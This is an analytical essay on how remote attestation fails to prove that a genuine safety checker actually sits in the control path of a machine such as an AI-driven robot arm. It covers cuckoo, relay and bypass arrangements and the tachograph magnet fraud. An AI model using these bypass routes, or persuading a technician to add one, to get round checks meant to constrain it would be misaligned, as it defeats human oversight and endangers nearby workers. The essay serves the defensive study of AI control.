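# Cuckoo and relay attacks on the attestation of safety checkers in physical devices

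## What does attestation prove about a safety checker, and what does it leave unproved?

A safety checker is a small trusted module between a controller and the machinery it drives. It examines each command, or a proof supplied with the command, and passes on only the commands that meet a safety rule. Some AI safety proposals rely on such a checker because the controller may be an AI system that nobody can fully inspect, while the checker can be simple enough for people to review line by line.

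People who do not own a machine, such as a regulator or an insurer, may want to know that its safety checker is running. The standard tool for this is remote attestation. A remote party, the verifier, sends a fresh challenge, and a hardware module responds with a signed statement of what it is and what code it runs. The statement can be true without showing that the module is in the machine the verifier is asking about.

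### Checkers in front of machines

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes an ambitious version of this idea called a "provable contract", which it defines as "secure hardware that controls action by checking compliance with a formal specification". Under such a contract, a DNA synthesizer would not run and a drone would not fly without a proof that the action was safe. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. The paper cites a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes up 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted and possibly hostile AI can therefore find the proof and a cheap device can check it, since a sound checker rejects any purported proof of a false theorem, however intelligent the AI that produced it.

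Under the definition, the hardware must both check compliance and control the action. Mathematics secures the checking, but control depends on how the machine is built and wired. An adversary who cannot forge a proof may find it much easier to bypass the device that checks for one.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the physical side is unfinished. Their open problems include a formal framework for hardware, provable models of tamper detection, and trustworthy sensors. A year later, in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro described provable contracts as "rather simple provable hardware". That may well be right about the chip, but one commenter there objected to the wider programme that safety is a property of a whole system, including its surroundings. The objection applies literally to a checker, because a perfect chip can still be cabled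 to the wrong device.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) works out a version for software agents in far more detail. The AI agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sandbox that holds the agent's only channel to its tools. Each tool call must carry a machine-readable proof that the call keeps the agreed terms, whatever the outside world answers. The Airlock forms the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the call only if the proof is valid. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, with a budget of 2,000 euros and a rule that every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement is false and can't be proved, and the Airlock blocks the booking without needing to work out the agent's motives.

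For digital operations such as payments, bookings and documents, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every instant, even against a malicious agent. One of the theorem's assumptions is isolation, meaning that the agent affects the system only through calls that the Airlock has selected. An appendix covers what happens without it. If the agent can also pay a merchant directly, it no longer matters that the Airlock's own payment routine follows the rules, because money can leave without going through that routine.

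The family can check that the Airlock is the real one because both parties verify the running build by remote attestation before they sign. The attestation can also cover the sandbox that keeps the agent away from the network and the payment credentials, since the sandbox is itself largely software and configuration. Ciliberto and colleagues require that the attested configuration actually provide this isolation. When a safety checker controls access to a physical machine, however, the isolation consists of cables, connectors and cabinet doors, which a measurement of software does not cover.

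### A robot arm

With an industrial robot arm, for example, a planner works out where the arm should go and sends commands down a cable to the checker. The planner is a computer that may host an AI model, and the checker is a board with its own processor and security chip. The checker compares each command with the safety rule, such as keeping the hand below a set speed whenever a person is within reach. It sends commands that meet the rule down a second cable to the motor drive, the power electronics that convert each command into the current that turns the motor.

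The control path runs from the planner through the checker and the drive to the motor. The drive and the motor together form the actuator, and any other route by which a command or power reaches the actuator is a bypass. The verifier, which may be a safety authority in another city, wants to know that there is no bypass, but it cannot see the arm and can only exchange messages with whatever answers.

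### One attestation, step by step

Before attestation can take place, the chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and certifies the key. Someone who knows the checker's software, usually its developer, also supplies the measurement that a correct copy should produce. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force, call the manufacturer an endorser and the supplier of the measurement a reference-value provider. The exchange then runs as follows.

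1. **Nonce.** The verifier draws a random number, to be used once, and sends it to the board. In *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for catching cheats in Linux games, the server draws 32 random bytes, keeps them until the reply comes in, and deletes them once it has judged the reply. Without this step an operator could record a good answer, change the code, and play the recording back. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) gives the same reason for the nonce.
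2. **Measurement.** The board retrieves a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The board took this fingerprint when it started up, typically in layers: permanent code in read-only memory measures the next program before starting it, and that program measures the one after.
3. **Signature.** The security chip signs the measurement and the nonce together, so nobody can pair an old measurement with a new nonce.
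4. **Certificate.** The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a chip the manufacturer made. In AMD's system for protected virtual machines, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, the key derives from fuses set in the chip at the factory, and the verifier follows a chain of certificates back to AMD.
5. **Judgement.** The verifier compares the measurement with the expected value and accepts or rejects.

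Let *m* be the measurement, *n* the nonce and *k* the chip's secret key. The board returns *m*, *n*, the signature Sign(*k*; *m*, *n*) and the certificate for *k*. The verifier accepts if the certificate traces back to the manufacturer, the signature is valid, *n* is the nonce it just sent, and *m* is on its list of good values.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) separates the last two steps, which are easy to confuse. The signature shows whether the evidence is authentic, and the contents of the evidence show whether the platform is in a good state. If the signature is valid but the measurement is wrong, the evidence is authentic and shows that the platform is not in a good state.

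### Four claims

A safety authority that receives a good answer from the robot arm's checker may be tempted to believe all of the following:

- The module is genuine.
- It runs the expected code.
- It is answering now.
- Every command that moves the arm passes through it.

The signature, read together with the certificate and the list of good values, supports the first three, each with a qualification.

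The proof that the module is genuine depends on the root of trust, the hardware and code that attestation assumes are uncompromised. This assumption sometimes fails. Asad and colleagues report that researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the root attestation secret from first-generation chips of the AMD design, which let them forge reports. The AMD design also relies on whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the silicon. It may be reasonable to trust a cloud company with this, but a robot arm is hosted by its operator, the party the authority has doubts about.

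A measurement shows which program the board loaded. Asad and colleagues stress that this is "identity, not behavior", since a backdoored program also gets an accurate fingerprint. Somebody has to establish separately that the expected code enforces the rule. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) points out that, in attestation generally, a signature does not make a measurement accurate. Birkholz and colleagues note that the Trusted Platform Module, a common type of security chip, relies on another component to supply its measurements, which makes that component part of the root of trust as well.

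"Now" means that the board signed after the verifier drew the nonce. This holds only if the verifier's software compares the nonce it drew with the one the board signed. Such software can get this wrong, as the freshness gap in that last paper's title suggests.

Engineers can work on all of these weaknesses. But even if nobody could open the chip, the code were proven correct, and the verifier handled its nonces without error, the fourth claim, the in-path claim, would be no better supported than before.

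Suppose a safety checker runs on a board that sits between the planner and the drive on Monday, as designed. On Tuesday the operator runs a cable from the planner straight to the drive and puts the board on a shelf, with its power and network still connected. When the verifier sends a challenge on each day, the board returns the expected measurement and the correct nonce, with a valid signature and the same certificate. The verifier's judgement depends only on this response, so it reaches the same result on both days, even though the checker no longer governs the arm on Tuesday. A longer key or a better hash function would not help, because every part of the response is already correct.

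Wednesday is worse in a way. The operator puts the board back in its proper place and adds a second cable from the planner to a service port on the drive. The board now handles real commands for the real arm and blocks the dangerous ones that reach it. The other dangerous commands go through the second cable, so even a complete and accurate log of the board's traffic would show nothing wrong.

The reasoning that the safety authority would like to rely on goes like this:

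1. Every command that moves the arm has passed the checker.
2. Every command that passes the checker meets the safety rule.
3. So every command that moves the arm meets the safety rule.

Attestation helps establish the second premise by identifying the code, but a proof or an audit of that code must establish the rest. The first premise, the in-path claim, covers all routes to the motor, including those that never touch the board. A module can report its own keys, its own code and the traffic at its own ports, but it cannot measure the absence of a cable somewhere else. This fits Birkholz and colleagues' description of attestation as one party producing believable information about itself.

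### Could the checker report more?

The checker's code could also test what it is connected to by exchanging messages with the drive, sensing the electrical load on its output, and including the findings in the signed answer. The findings would be evidence that a drive, or a convincing stand-in for one, is connected to the checker. These tests would detect an attacker who disconnected the checker from the drive without attaching a convincing stand-in, but not one who left the right drive connected and used a second input on it to bypass the checker.

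*RFC 9334* develops this idea further in what it calls a composite device. Its example is a large network router with many slots. Each slot produces evidence about itself, and a main slot collects it all and adds evidence about the layout of the whole router. A robot arm could use the same arrangement if its drive also had a security chip, which would at least give the verifier two sources of evidence instead of one. But the arm's main module would get its information about the layout through its own internal links, so its evidence might not show a link that somebody had secretly added, or a different drive clamped onto the motor's power leads.

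The same document has a use case closer to the robot arm, covering power grids, traffic control and chemical plants, where a wrong command does physical harm. Birkholz and colleagues place the decision in the device connected to the dangerous equipment, which requires an attestation from whatever is trying to control it and accepts commands only from requesters that are within policy. This differs from a remote authority requesting an attestation from the checker, because a drive that rejects unapproved commands would also reject those arriving on the second cable. However, the drive would need to authenticate its commands, and the one in the example acts on any command it receives.

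Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal can also be read in a way that avoids the gap. They envisage whole machines as provably compliant hardware, so one proof would cover the checker, the drive and the wiring between them, and presumably one tamper-detecting enclosure would contain them all. The in-path claim would then hold by construction. However, the evidence for it would come from the people who designed and sealed the machine, since the attested module still couldn't supply it, and would last only as long as the seal. The enclosure would also have to contain the motor, because an operator who can reach the motor's leads can power it from another drive.

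The robot arm as it stands has a separate board and an ordinary drive, so an operator can deceive the authority without tampering with the chip. A genuine checker running the right code can answer from anywhere the challenge can reach. In a cuckoo attack, the operator persuades the verifier that the answer comes from inside the arm when it comes from elsewhere.

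## How can a genuine checker vouch for a device it does not control?

The cuckoo attack is named after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Parno described it for personal computers in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), and *simTPM* (2019), a security-chip design for mobile devices, credits Parno with identifying the problem first.

In Parno's example, Alice wants to know that her computer is free of malware before she types a password into it. The computer contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Alice carries a small device she trusts, such as a USB fob, that can send the TPM a challenge and check the signature on the answer. But malware on her computer intercepts the challenge and sends it over the internet to the attacker's own computer, which runs clean software. That computer's TPM signs an accurate statement of what software it is running, the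 malware passes the statement to Alice's fob, and the fob accepts it. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't prevent this, because it shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM but not which computer that TPM is in.

### Parno's contradiction

Parno wrote out the reasoning that Alice relies on as six axioms about people *p*, computers *c* and chips *t*.

| | Axiom | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ SaysSecure(*p*, *c*) → PhysSecure(*c*) | If a trusted person says a computer is physically secure, it is. |
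| 2 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(*c*) → ¬TrustedT(*t*) | A chip in a computer that is not physically secure is untrustworthy. |
| 3 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ PhysSecure(*c*) → TrustedT(*t*) | A chip in a physically secure computer is trustworthy. |
| 4 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ TrustedT(*t*) → TrustedC(*c*) | A computer with a trustworthy chip is trustworthy, because the chip's attestations show what software it runs. |
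| 5 | On(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬TrustedT(*t*) → ¬TrustedC(*c*) | A computer with an untrustworthy chip is untrustworthy. |
| 6 | CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*) | If a computer reports that it contains a chip, it does. |

Parno then adds five facts about Alice's situation. Alice trusts herself, and she says that her computer C is physically secure. The attacker's chip T is in the attacker's machine M, which is not physically secure because the attacker can open it. Malware makes C report that it contains T.

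From these facts Alice can conclude both that C is trustworthy and that it is untrustworthy. C is physically secure (axiom 1) and T is in C (axiom 6), so T is trustworthy (axiom 3), and therefore C is too (axiom 4). But T is also in M, which makes T untrustworthy (axiom 2), and because T is in C, C is untrustworthy as well (axiom 5).

All five facts can hold at once in the real world, so the contradiction means that at least one axiom is false. The error is in axiom 6, which places a chip in C that is really in M. Parno keeps the other five axioms and revises the sixth so that Alice must learn which chip is in her computer from a hardwired connection or a trusted person. Deleting axiom 6 would not work, because Alice could not then conclude that her computer contains any chip at all.

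### The same reasoning about the arm

For the robot arm, On(*t*, *c*), "chip *t* resides on computer *c*", becomes Gates(*v*, *a*), "checker *v* gates actuator *a*". It means that every command which moves *a* has passed *v*, so it is the in-path claim in symbols. Genuine(*v*) means that *v* is a genuine checker running the expected code, and Safe(*a*) means that every command which moves *a* meets the safety rule. Presented(*v*, *a*) means that the operator presents *v* to the authority as the checker in front of *a*. The authority's reasoning then needs two axioms:

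- A: Gates(*v*, *a*) ∧ Genuine(*v*) → Safe(*a*)
- B: Presented(*v*, *a*) → Gates(*v*, *a*)

On the Tuesday of the earlier example, the checker is on a shelf, but the operator still presents the board as the arm's checker. Attestation correctly establishes Genuine(*v*). Axiom B then gives Gates(*v*, *a*), and axiom A gives Safe(*a*). But the arm swings past a worker at full speed, so Safe(*a*) is false.

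Axiom A follows from the definitions if the expected code enforces the rule. The failure must therefore be in axiom B, the counterpart of Parno's axiom 6. In both cases, the verifier lets the party being checked decide which machine the evidence is about.

The contradiction for the arm is in one respect worse than Parno's. Parno's depends on the attacker's chip being untrustworthy, since TPMs were designed to be cheap and to resist only software attacks. For the arm, axiom B leads to a false conclusion even if the checker is impossible to open, its code is perfect and everything it signs is true.

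A checker can also be in the right place without gating the device. Manufacturers have traditionally soldered the TPM to the motherboard, next to the start-up code that begins the measurements, and *simTPM* notes that only a sophisticated hardware attack can break that bond. So once Alice knows which chip is in her computer, most of her problem is solved. The authority, by contrast, could know for certain that the right checker is in the right cabinet and still be wrong about whether it gates the arm, because a second cable might bypass the checker. A trusted person who vouched for the checker's location, as in one of Parno's repairs, would have to vouch for the wiring too.

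### When the verifier already knows the key

Alice falls for the attack because she doesn't know her own chip's public key. If she did, her fob would reject a signature from the attacker's chip. The authority could therefore record the public key of the arm's checker at installation and accept only that checker's signatures.

*Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that gets past this, using the example of a public kiosk such as a cash machine or voting terminal. The attacker takes the genuine kiosk away, puts an impostor in its place and connects the two by a fast data link. When a user inserts a smart card, the card sends a challenge to the impostor, which forwards it to the genuine kiosk. That kiosk's TPM signs the correct measurements with the right key. The card checks the signature with the matching public key and detects no problem, so the user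 types confidential information into the impostor.

Fink and colleagues think that Parno overstated the difficulty of distributing public keys, although they concede that organisations often implement key systems badly. They assume that the user has the correct key and only needs to confirm that the chip is nearby. They propose doing this by measuring how long the chip takes to answer.

They also consider a remedy from earlier work, in which the two ends agree on a secret during attestation and encrypt everything they exchange afterwards. This shuts out an impostor when both ends are computers, but it doesn't suit a kiosk, because a person types on whatever keyboard is there and can't encrypt the keystrokes. An ordinary motor has the same problem, because it turns when current flows through its windings, whether or not the authority has an encrypted connection to the checker.

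### Could the checker notice that it has moved?

Even an honest checker would find it difficult to raise the alarm when somebody removes it from the arm. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik, 2020) explains why. Even when a verifier and a root of trust are both honest and cooperate, it is hard for them to establish whether the root of trust is inside a particular device, because the root of trust has no information of its own about which device it is in.

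One of their examples is a confidential meeting whose host wants proof that everyone's microphone is off. Each phone keeps a secure log of microphone use, and the phone's root of trust attests to the log. An attendee who wants to record the meeting can leave a second phone elsewhere with its microphone off and have the phone in the room forward the host's request to that second phone. The host then receives an accurate log from the wrong phone. A safety checker left on a shelf, controlling no device, would also produce an accurate log with no dangerous commands in it.

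Instructions can reach the wrong device in the same way. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out that when a user tells an infected device to erase or update itself, a different device may carry out the instruction and confirm it. If the authority ordered a lower speed limit for the arm, a displaced checker could install the new limit and sign a confirmation while the arm kept operating as before.

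If the verifier connects to the device by cable, no other device nearby can answer in its place. But malware inside the device can still forward the challenge over the network to an accomplice's device. To prevent this, a root of trust could verify the software path between itself and the cable port, and refuse any challenge that doesn't arrive through that port. An honest root of trust in the accomplice's device would then refuse the forwarded challenge, because it arrived over the network.

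The attacker can respond with what De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues call an accomplice challenger, a second machine that plugs into the accomplice's device with the expected kind of cable and repeats the verifier's messages exactly. The root of trust in that device receives the same input as in an honest exchange, so it answers. More generally, if one machine can deliver a challenge through an interface, another machine with the same capabilities can deliver it again. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues present this as an observation and don't prove it, but it is hard to see how any refinement of the port would avoid the problem. They instead use a human fingerprint as the challenge, since an accomplice cannot easily copy one on the spot.

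For instance, the authority might have the checker respond only to challenges that arrive through a special connector inside the arm's cabinet. The operator could still take the checker to a workbench, fit an identical connector there and send the challenge through it.

Putting more information into the signed message, such as the arm's serial number, may not prevent the attack. Adding a missing name to a message has repaired many older protocols in which an honest party ended up connected to the wrong partner. But *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (Sethi, Peltonen and Aura, 2019) shows that this repair doesn't work for Bluetooth pairing and similar procedures, where a user picks out a device by seeing or touching it. The physical object is not a string of bits, so no one can put it into a message or feed it to a cryptographic function. The paper's formal model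 includes identifiers for physical devices, but only to record events, such as a user's intention to pair two devices, and the protocol can never transmit them. Under this restriction, an automated protocol checker found sequences in which the user ends up paired with the wrong device, which may itself be honest.

The authority is somewhat better off than a Bluetooth user, because it can keep a register of which checker belongs to which arm. But the serial number in the signed message comes either from the checker's memory or from whatever the checker is plugged into. A number stored in memory stays the same when someone moves the checker to a shelf, and a stand-in for the arm can supply a number that the checker reads from its connection.

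A second security chip in the drive would give the authority a second signed statement, but the two statements might come from different machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of "mix-and-match" attack in cloud computing. The attacker runs a protected virtual machine on one computer, where it produces a genuine attestation, and forwards all queries meant for the TPM to another computer in a reputable data centre. Both statements are genuine, but together they are misleading unless something links them to the same machine. *PRA-TLS* links two protected programs in this way by letting them derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine. Forwarding the request to another machine produces a different key, so the check fails. However, a motor has no protected program that could derive a key.

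### Five arrangements

Applied to the arm, these attacks and the cabling tricks described earlier give five arrangements, which an operator can also combine.

1. Another device's checker answers. The arm's own checker is missing, broken or altered, and the operator forwards the challenge to a genuine checker on a different machine. This is Parno's version, and it fails if the authority knows which key to expect.
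2. The arm's own checker answers, but the operator has moved it aside. The authority receives a signature from exactly the key it expects. Fink and colleagues' captive kiosk comes closest, although their attacker takes away the whole machine and this operator removes only the checker.
3. The checker stays in place and a parallel route reaches the motor. The route might be a second cable to the drive's service port, a wireless maintenance link, or another drive connected to the motor's power leads.
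4. The displaced checker drives a dummy load. The operator connects the checker's output to a spare drive and motor, or to a simulator, so that any tests the checker runs on its output give normal results.
5. The operator uses the bypass only between checks. The in-path claim is true whenever the authority asks and false for some of the time in between.

Arrangement 4 applies the accomplice idea to the checker's output, where a dummy load imitates the actuator just as an accomplice challenger imitates the verifier on the input side. The simplest convincing dummy load is a second drive and motor of the same model, which responds like the original apart from small manufacturing differences. A simulator may be cheaper, but its builder has to anticipate every electrical test the checker might run.

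In arrangement 3 the checker is connected to the real drive, so the operator needs no dummy load. However, many checkers would need to know the arm's position to judge whether a command is safe. If the drive reports that position back through the checker, commands sent by the second route will show up as movement the checker never approved. The operator would then have to falsify the position reports as well, or keep the unapproved movements too small or too rare to stand out.

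### Arrangement 2, message by message

Suppose that the authority has registered the key of the arm's checker, which rules out arrangement 1. The checker is on the shelf again, still powered and on the network. The next check goes like this, with *n*, *m* and *k* again standing for the nonce, the measurement and the chip's secret key:

1. The authority draws *n* and sends it to the checker's network address.
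2. The site's network delivers *n* to the board on the shelf. Nobody has to intercept or forward anything, because the board kept its address when it moved.
3. Meanwhile, the planner sends the drive a command to swing the arm at full speed. The drive obeys, and the arm moves with a person in reach.
4. The board retrieves *m*, signs *m* and *n* with *k*, and returns *m*, *n*, the signature and its certificate.
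5. The authority makes its usual checks, which all succeed, and finds that the signature also matches the key registered for this arm. It accepts.

Step 3 is the dangerous event, and no other step depends on it. The nonce shows that the board signed after step 1, the certificate shows that the manufacturer made the chip, and the register shows that the chip was the one installed in this arm. All of this is true. A tamper-proof casing protects the key and the code inside the board, but the operator doesn't need to open it, so even a casing that erased the key when drilled would not be triggered.

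The checker could record if someone unplugs its cables and report it in its next signed answer. An operator who expected this would connect stand-ins on both sides, which leads to arrangement 4. The operator would have to make the change without a noticeable interruption or pass it off as maintenance.

A short calculation shows why analysing the same messages more carefully won't help. Let *T* be everything the authority receives during a check, including the time at which it arrives, and let *D* be any rule for deciding whether to accept. *T* depends on the nonce, on what is inside the checker, on what the checker observes at its ports, and on the network between the checker and the authority. If all of these are the same when the checker is in the path as when it is displaced, then for every rule *D*

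P(*D* accepts | in path) = P(*D* accepts | displaced).

So a rule that accepts 99% of honest arms also accepts 99% of arms with displaced checkers. The authority could reject more arms with displaced checkers only by also rejecting more honest arms.

With an imperfect dummy load, the two situations differ a little. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of *T*, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two situations give to any one event. Then

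|P(*D* accepts | in path) − P(*D* accepts | displaced)| ≤ δ.

If δ is 0.02, a rule that accepts 99% of honest arms in a single check must also accept at least 97% of displaced checkers. The operator wants a dummy load that makes δ small, while the authority wants tests or evidence from outside the checker that make it large.

### Malware and owners with tools

How easily an attacker can set up the five arrangements depends on whether it can touch the hardware. An AI system that has taken over the planner can send any message the planner can, but it can't move a cable, while the arm's owner can do both.

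| Arrangement | With software access only | With tools and access to the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Another checker answers | Possible if the attacker controls the network path of the challenge | Possible |
| 2. Own checker moved aside | Needs command routing that software can change | Move one cable |
| 3. Parallel route | Needs an existing second route to the drive | Add a cable or a second drive |
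| 4. Dummy load | Needs arrangement 2 and a simulator | Connect a spare drive and motor, or a simulator |
| 5. Bypass between checks | Needs a route that software can open and close | Fit a switch, or move cables between checks |

Suppose the only connection from the planner to the drive runs through the checker. Malware on the planner might be able to relay the authority's challenges to another site, but it would gain nothing, because the arm's own checker would still block dangerous commands. Relaying would be useful to an attacker who wanted to hide that the arm's checker had been disabled or altered. The malware Parno describes has an advantage over malware on the planner, since it already runs on the computer whose condition it misreports.

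Simple wiring that a trusted person has inspected therefore protects well against an attacker who has only software access. It protects less well if the drive also accepts diagnostic commands over the factory network, because the attacker may then have arrangement 3 without anybody touching the hardware. An AI system might also persuade a technician to plug in a cable, which would give the system some of the owner's abilities.

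The usual classification of attackers doesn't quite fit an owner who moves cables. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) distinguishes software attackers from two kinds of physical attacker. A non-intrusive attacker can read any part of the target's memory but can't write to it. An intrusive attacker takes the device offline for some time and can then read and write to its memory. The owner in arrangement 2 takes the arm offline, perhaps for a few minutes, but doesn't read or change the checker's memory, so protecting that memory better wouldn't stop this owner.

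Parno assumes that the hardware of the device under examination is intact, as do De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues. In Parno's model, Alice vouches for her own computer. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude changes to the device, to any hardware root of trust, and to the built-in circuit that connects a trusted sensor to the root of trust. An owner can still carry out the attacks they describe, because an owner can run any software that malware could run. Their defences are harder to apply against an owner. A hardwired port shows Alice which chip is in her computer only because nobody has rewired the computer, and an owner can rewire the arm. Parno's first axiom also needs a trusted person to vouch for the hardware. The authority has no equivalent, since the person best placed to do that is the operator, whose honesty is in question.

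Cloud computing has a similar gap, which researchers have mostly filled by trusting the data centre's operator. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that conventional attestation proves what code is running but not where. Location matters because, as Rezabek and colleagues report, attackers with physical access have defeated the protection of server memory with equipment that costs under $1,000. Sakurai has the operator sign a certificate for each processor's unique number, so that a verifier can tell whose processor produced an attestation. Rezabek and colleagues similarly rely on the cloud provider to certify its hardware. They assume there is no physical tampering, arguing that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from an attack.

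That argument is weaker for a factory owner, who may benefit directly from an arm that moves faster than the safety rule allows. Sakurai's certificate would also remain valid in arrangement 2, even though the chip would be a few metres from where it should be, because the same organisation would still have the same chip.

An owner who extracted the checker's signing key would not need to relay anything, since any computer holding the key could answer in the checker's name. *ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) treats this kind of "emulation attack" separately from relaying. The five arrangements do not require the skill to extract a key, and in the second the owner only has to move a cable.

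## Has a genuine safety or compliance module been separated from the machine it governs in practice?

Since May 2006, newly registered lorries and coaches in the European Union have had to carry a digital tachograph, which records when the vehicle moves and how long each driver drives. Some drivers and haulage companies have defeated it without breaking into the recorder, by stopping the lorry's movement from registering. A genuine, certified device can then record a rest break while the lorry is on the motorway.

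The tachograph enforces maximum driving hours and minimum rest periods, partly for road safety. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) cites a study that found fatigue was the main cause of 6% of accidents involving trucks.

### From the gearbox to the roadside officer

A tachograph has a motion sensor and a recorder in the cab called the vehicle unit. Fitters usually screw the sensor into the gearbox, where it detects the movement of a part that turns whenever the vehicle moves. A cable carries the sensor's encrypted signal to the vehicle unit. Each driver also has a personal smart card, which stores at least 28 days of that driver's activities.

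Police and transport inspectors read the card or the vehicle unit at the roadside. The European Commission's *Directive 2009/4/EC* (2009) expands their standard equipment to include software that verifies the digital signature on the data. The sensor also needs a security certificate before its manufacturer can obtain type approval for it, according to a security profile published by Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products.

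The officer is therefore in much the same position as the safety authority with the robot arm. Both hold correctly signed data from a certified device inside a machine that somebody else owns. But the tachograph is easier to defeat than a checker. If an operator disconnects the arm's checker, the arm stops unless commands can reach it another way. In a lorry, information flows from the gearbox to the tachograph, so the lorry drives just as well when the tachograph receives nothing.

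### Hiding a moving lorry

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, analysed attacks on the tachograph in 2007. According to the Commission's summary of the findings, some people place a strong magnet near the motion sensor so that it fails to detect movement. Others alter the sensor's circuit, or insert a device into the cable so that the vehicle unit records a lower speed or none at all.

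The magnet is the clearest example of a genuine module cut off from its machine. The sensor detects no movement and sends a properly encrypted no-movement signal, which the vehicle unit stores. Nobody has opened the sensor or stolen a key, and the error arises before encryption. The European Commission's 2009 directive therefore tells officers to look for devices that alter data "prior to encryption".

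The magnet comes closest to the dummy load of the five arrangements described earlier, because the recorder receives exactly what it would in a parked lorry. The device in the cable also misleads the recorder, but it interferes with a link that encryption was supposed to protect, so better cryptography might stop some versions of it. Altering a sensor's circuit is ordinary tampering, since the sensor is no longer genuine.

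The magnet and the cable device both exploit parts of the tachograph outside the box in the cab. EU law makes the same division, defining the vehicle unit as the tachograph without the motion sensor and its cables (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, 2024).

Some drivers also cheat by using a colleague's driver card, or by declaring their own lost to obtain a second one. Using a colleague's card resembles an attack in which another device's checker responds, except that the genuine card belongs to the wrong person instead of the wrong machine.

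A truck that never appeared to move would attract attention, so a driver who cheats has reason to hide only the hours over the limit, which is the bypass between checks. The evidence can also be temporary. The European Commission reports a French case from a second Joint Research Centre study, published in 2010, in which officers stopped trucks at night that showed evident signs of fraud. Only a workshop could examine the trucks, and the workshops were closed until morning. Unless officers immobilised the truck, the driver could remove the proof overnight.

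### Who gains, and how much?

Haulage is fiercely competitive, and staff account for 30–40% of operating costs. A company whose drivers exceed the driving-time limits can therefore undercut one that complies. Drivers sometimes break the rules because their employers tell them to.

The European Commission sets out the incentive in a formula based on the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime. The expected gain from cheating is

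E(u) = (1 − p)u − pP − c,

where u is the benefit of cheating, p the probability of detection, P the penalty and c the cost of cheating, such as the price of a manipulation device. Member states had to check at least 3% of the days that drivers worked. Fines for the most serious offences ranged from 58.23 euros in Malta to 5,000 euros or more in Austria, Cyprus, Germany and Ireland.

If p is 0.03 for any one day, the expected fine pP is 150 euros for a fine of 5,000 euros and less than 2 euros at the Maltese rate. The true figures may be even lower, because an officer who checks a day's records can still miss a magnet. The calculation leaves out imprisonment, which seven of the 27 member states provided for. Still, the low expected fines help explain why companies were selling devices made specifically to tamper with tachograph signals.

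### How common was it?

Nobody knows precisely how common fraud is, and the European Commission states that quantitative historical data are not available. Its best figures are from 2007–2008, when member states reported around 300,000 offences concerning recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or about 3%. These include simple offences such as driving without a card.

Two European associations of traffic police and road inspectors, TISPOL and Euro Contrôle Route, told the Commission that magnets and similar devices accounted for around 30% of tachograph offences. They attributed around 40% of tachograph fraud to driver cards. Multiplying the 30% by the 300,000 offences gives roughly 90,000 cases of signal manipulation, or one in every hundred checks. This result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the associations' shares were informal estimates.

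Inspectors stop lorries that look suspicious, which raises the rate of manipulation found in roadside checks above the rate for all lorries, but they also miss successful manipulation, which lowers it. British authorities reportedly found fraud or manipulation in 10–20% of their roadside checks. British drivers may have cheated more, or Britain's officers, a small group described as well trained in one study, may have been better at choosing lorries and finding the fraud.

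The Commission's estimate for the whole fleet deserves less weight because its arithmetic is inconsistent. It assumes that 2% of vehicles break the tachograph rules and arrives at 45,000, but 2% of the six million vehicles it counts is 120,000. The figures do support the conclusion that separating a genuine recorder from its machine was a routine offence, common enough for television programmes in several countries to explain the magnet trick.

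### What gave the cheats away

Officers could detect manipulation when the recorded data showed a lorry doing something physically unrealistic. If a magnet takes effect at 80 kilometres an hour, for example, the record may show a loaded lorry stopping almost instantly. Under the 2009 directive, officers have software that produces a detailed speed profile before they inspect the equipment.

Other clues were events logged by the vehicle unit and broken seals on the motion sensor. Finding the device itself was harder, because sensors are difficult to reach at the roadside. Seals were supposed to make up for this by showing whether anyone had disturbed the connection between the sensor and the gearbox. But the Joint Research Centre found no common minimum standard for them. Their quality varied widely between countries, some were easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online.

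The system also relied on trusted people, much as Parno's Alice relies on someone to vouch for her computer. Approved workshops install, calibrate and seal tachographs. When authorities chose workshops for the digital system, they tried to exclude those with a history of fraud under the older paper system, which the Joint Research Centre put at around 30%. Some haulage companies ran their own workshops, so a company with a motive to cheat could also certify the installation.

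Audits rarely caught dishonest workshops. Dutch authorities had more success when an inspector arrived immediately after a calibration and asked the workshop to repeat it.

### A second source of motion data

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) requires the recorder to compare the motion sensor's data with at least one independent source of motion information. It cites the Joint Research Centre's report on attacks as the reason. The second source could be satellite positioning, the mobile phone network or another moving part of the vehicle. The regulation also requires sensors either to resist magnetic fields or to react to them in a way that makes the recorder log a fault. Both requirements applied from 1 October 2012.

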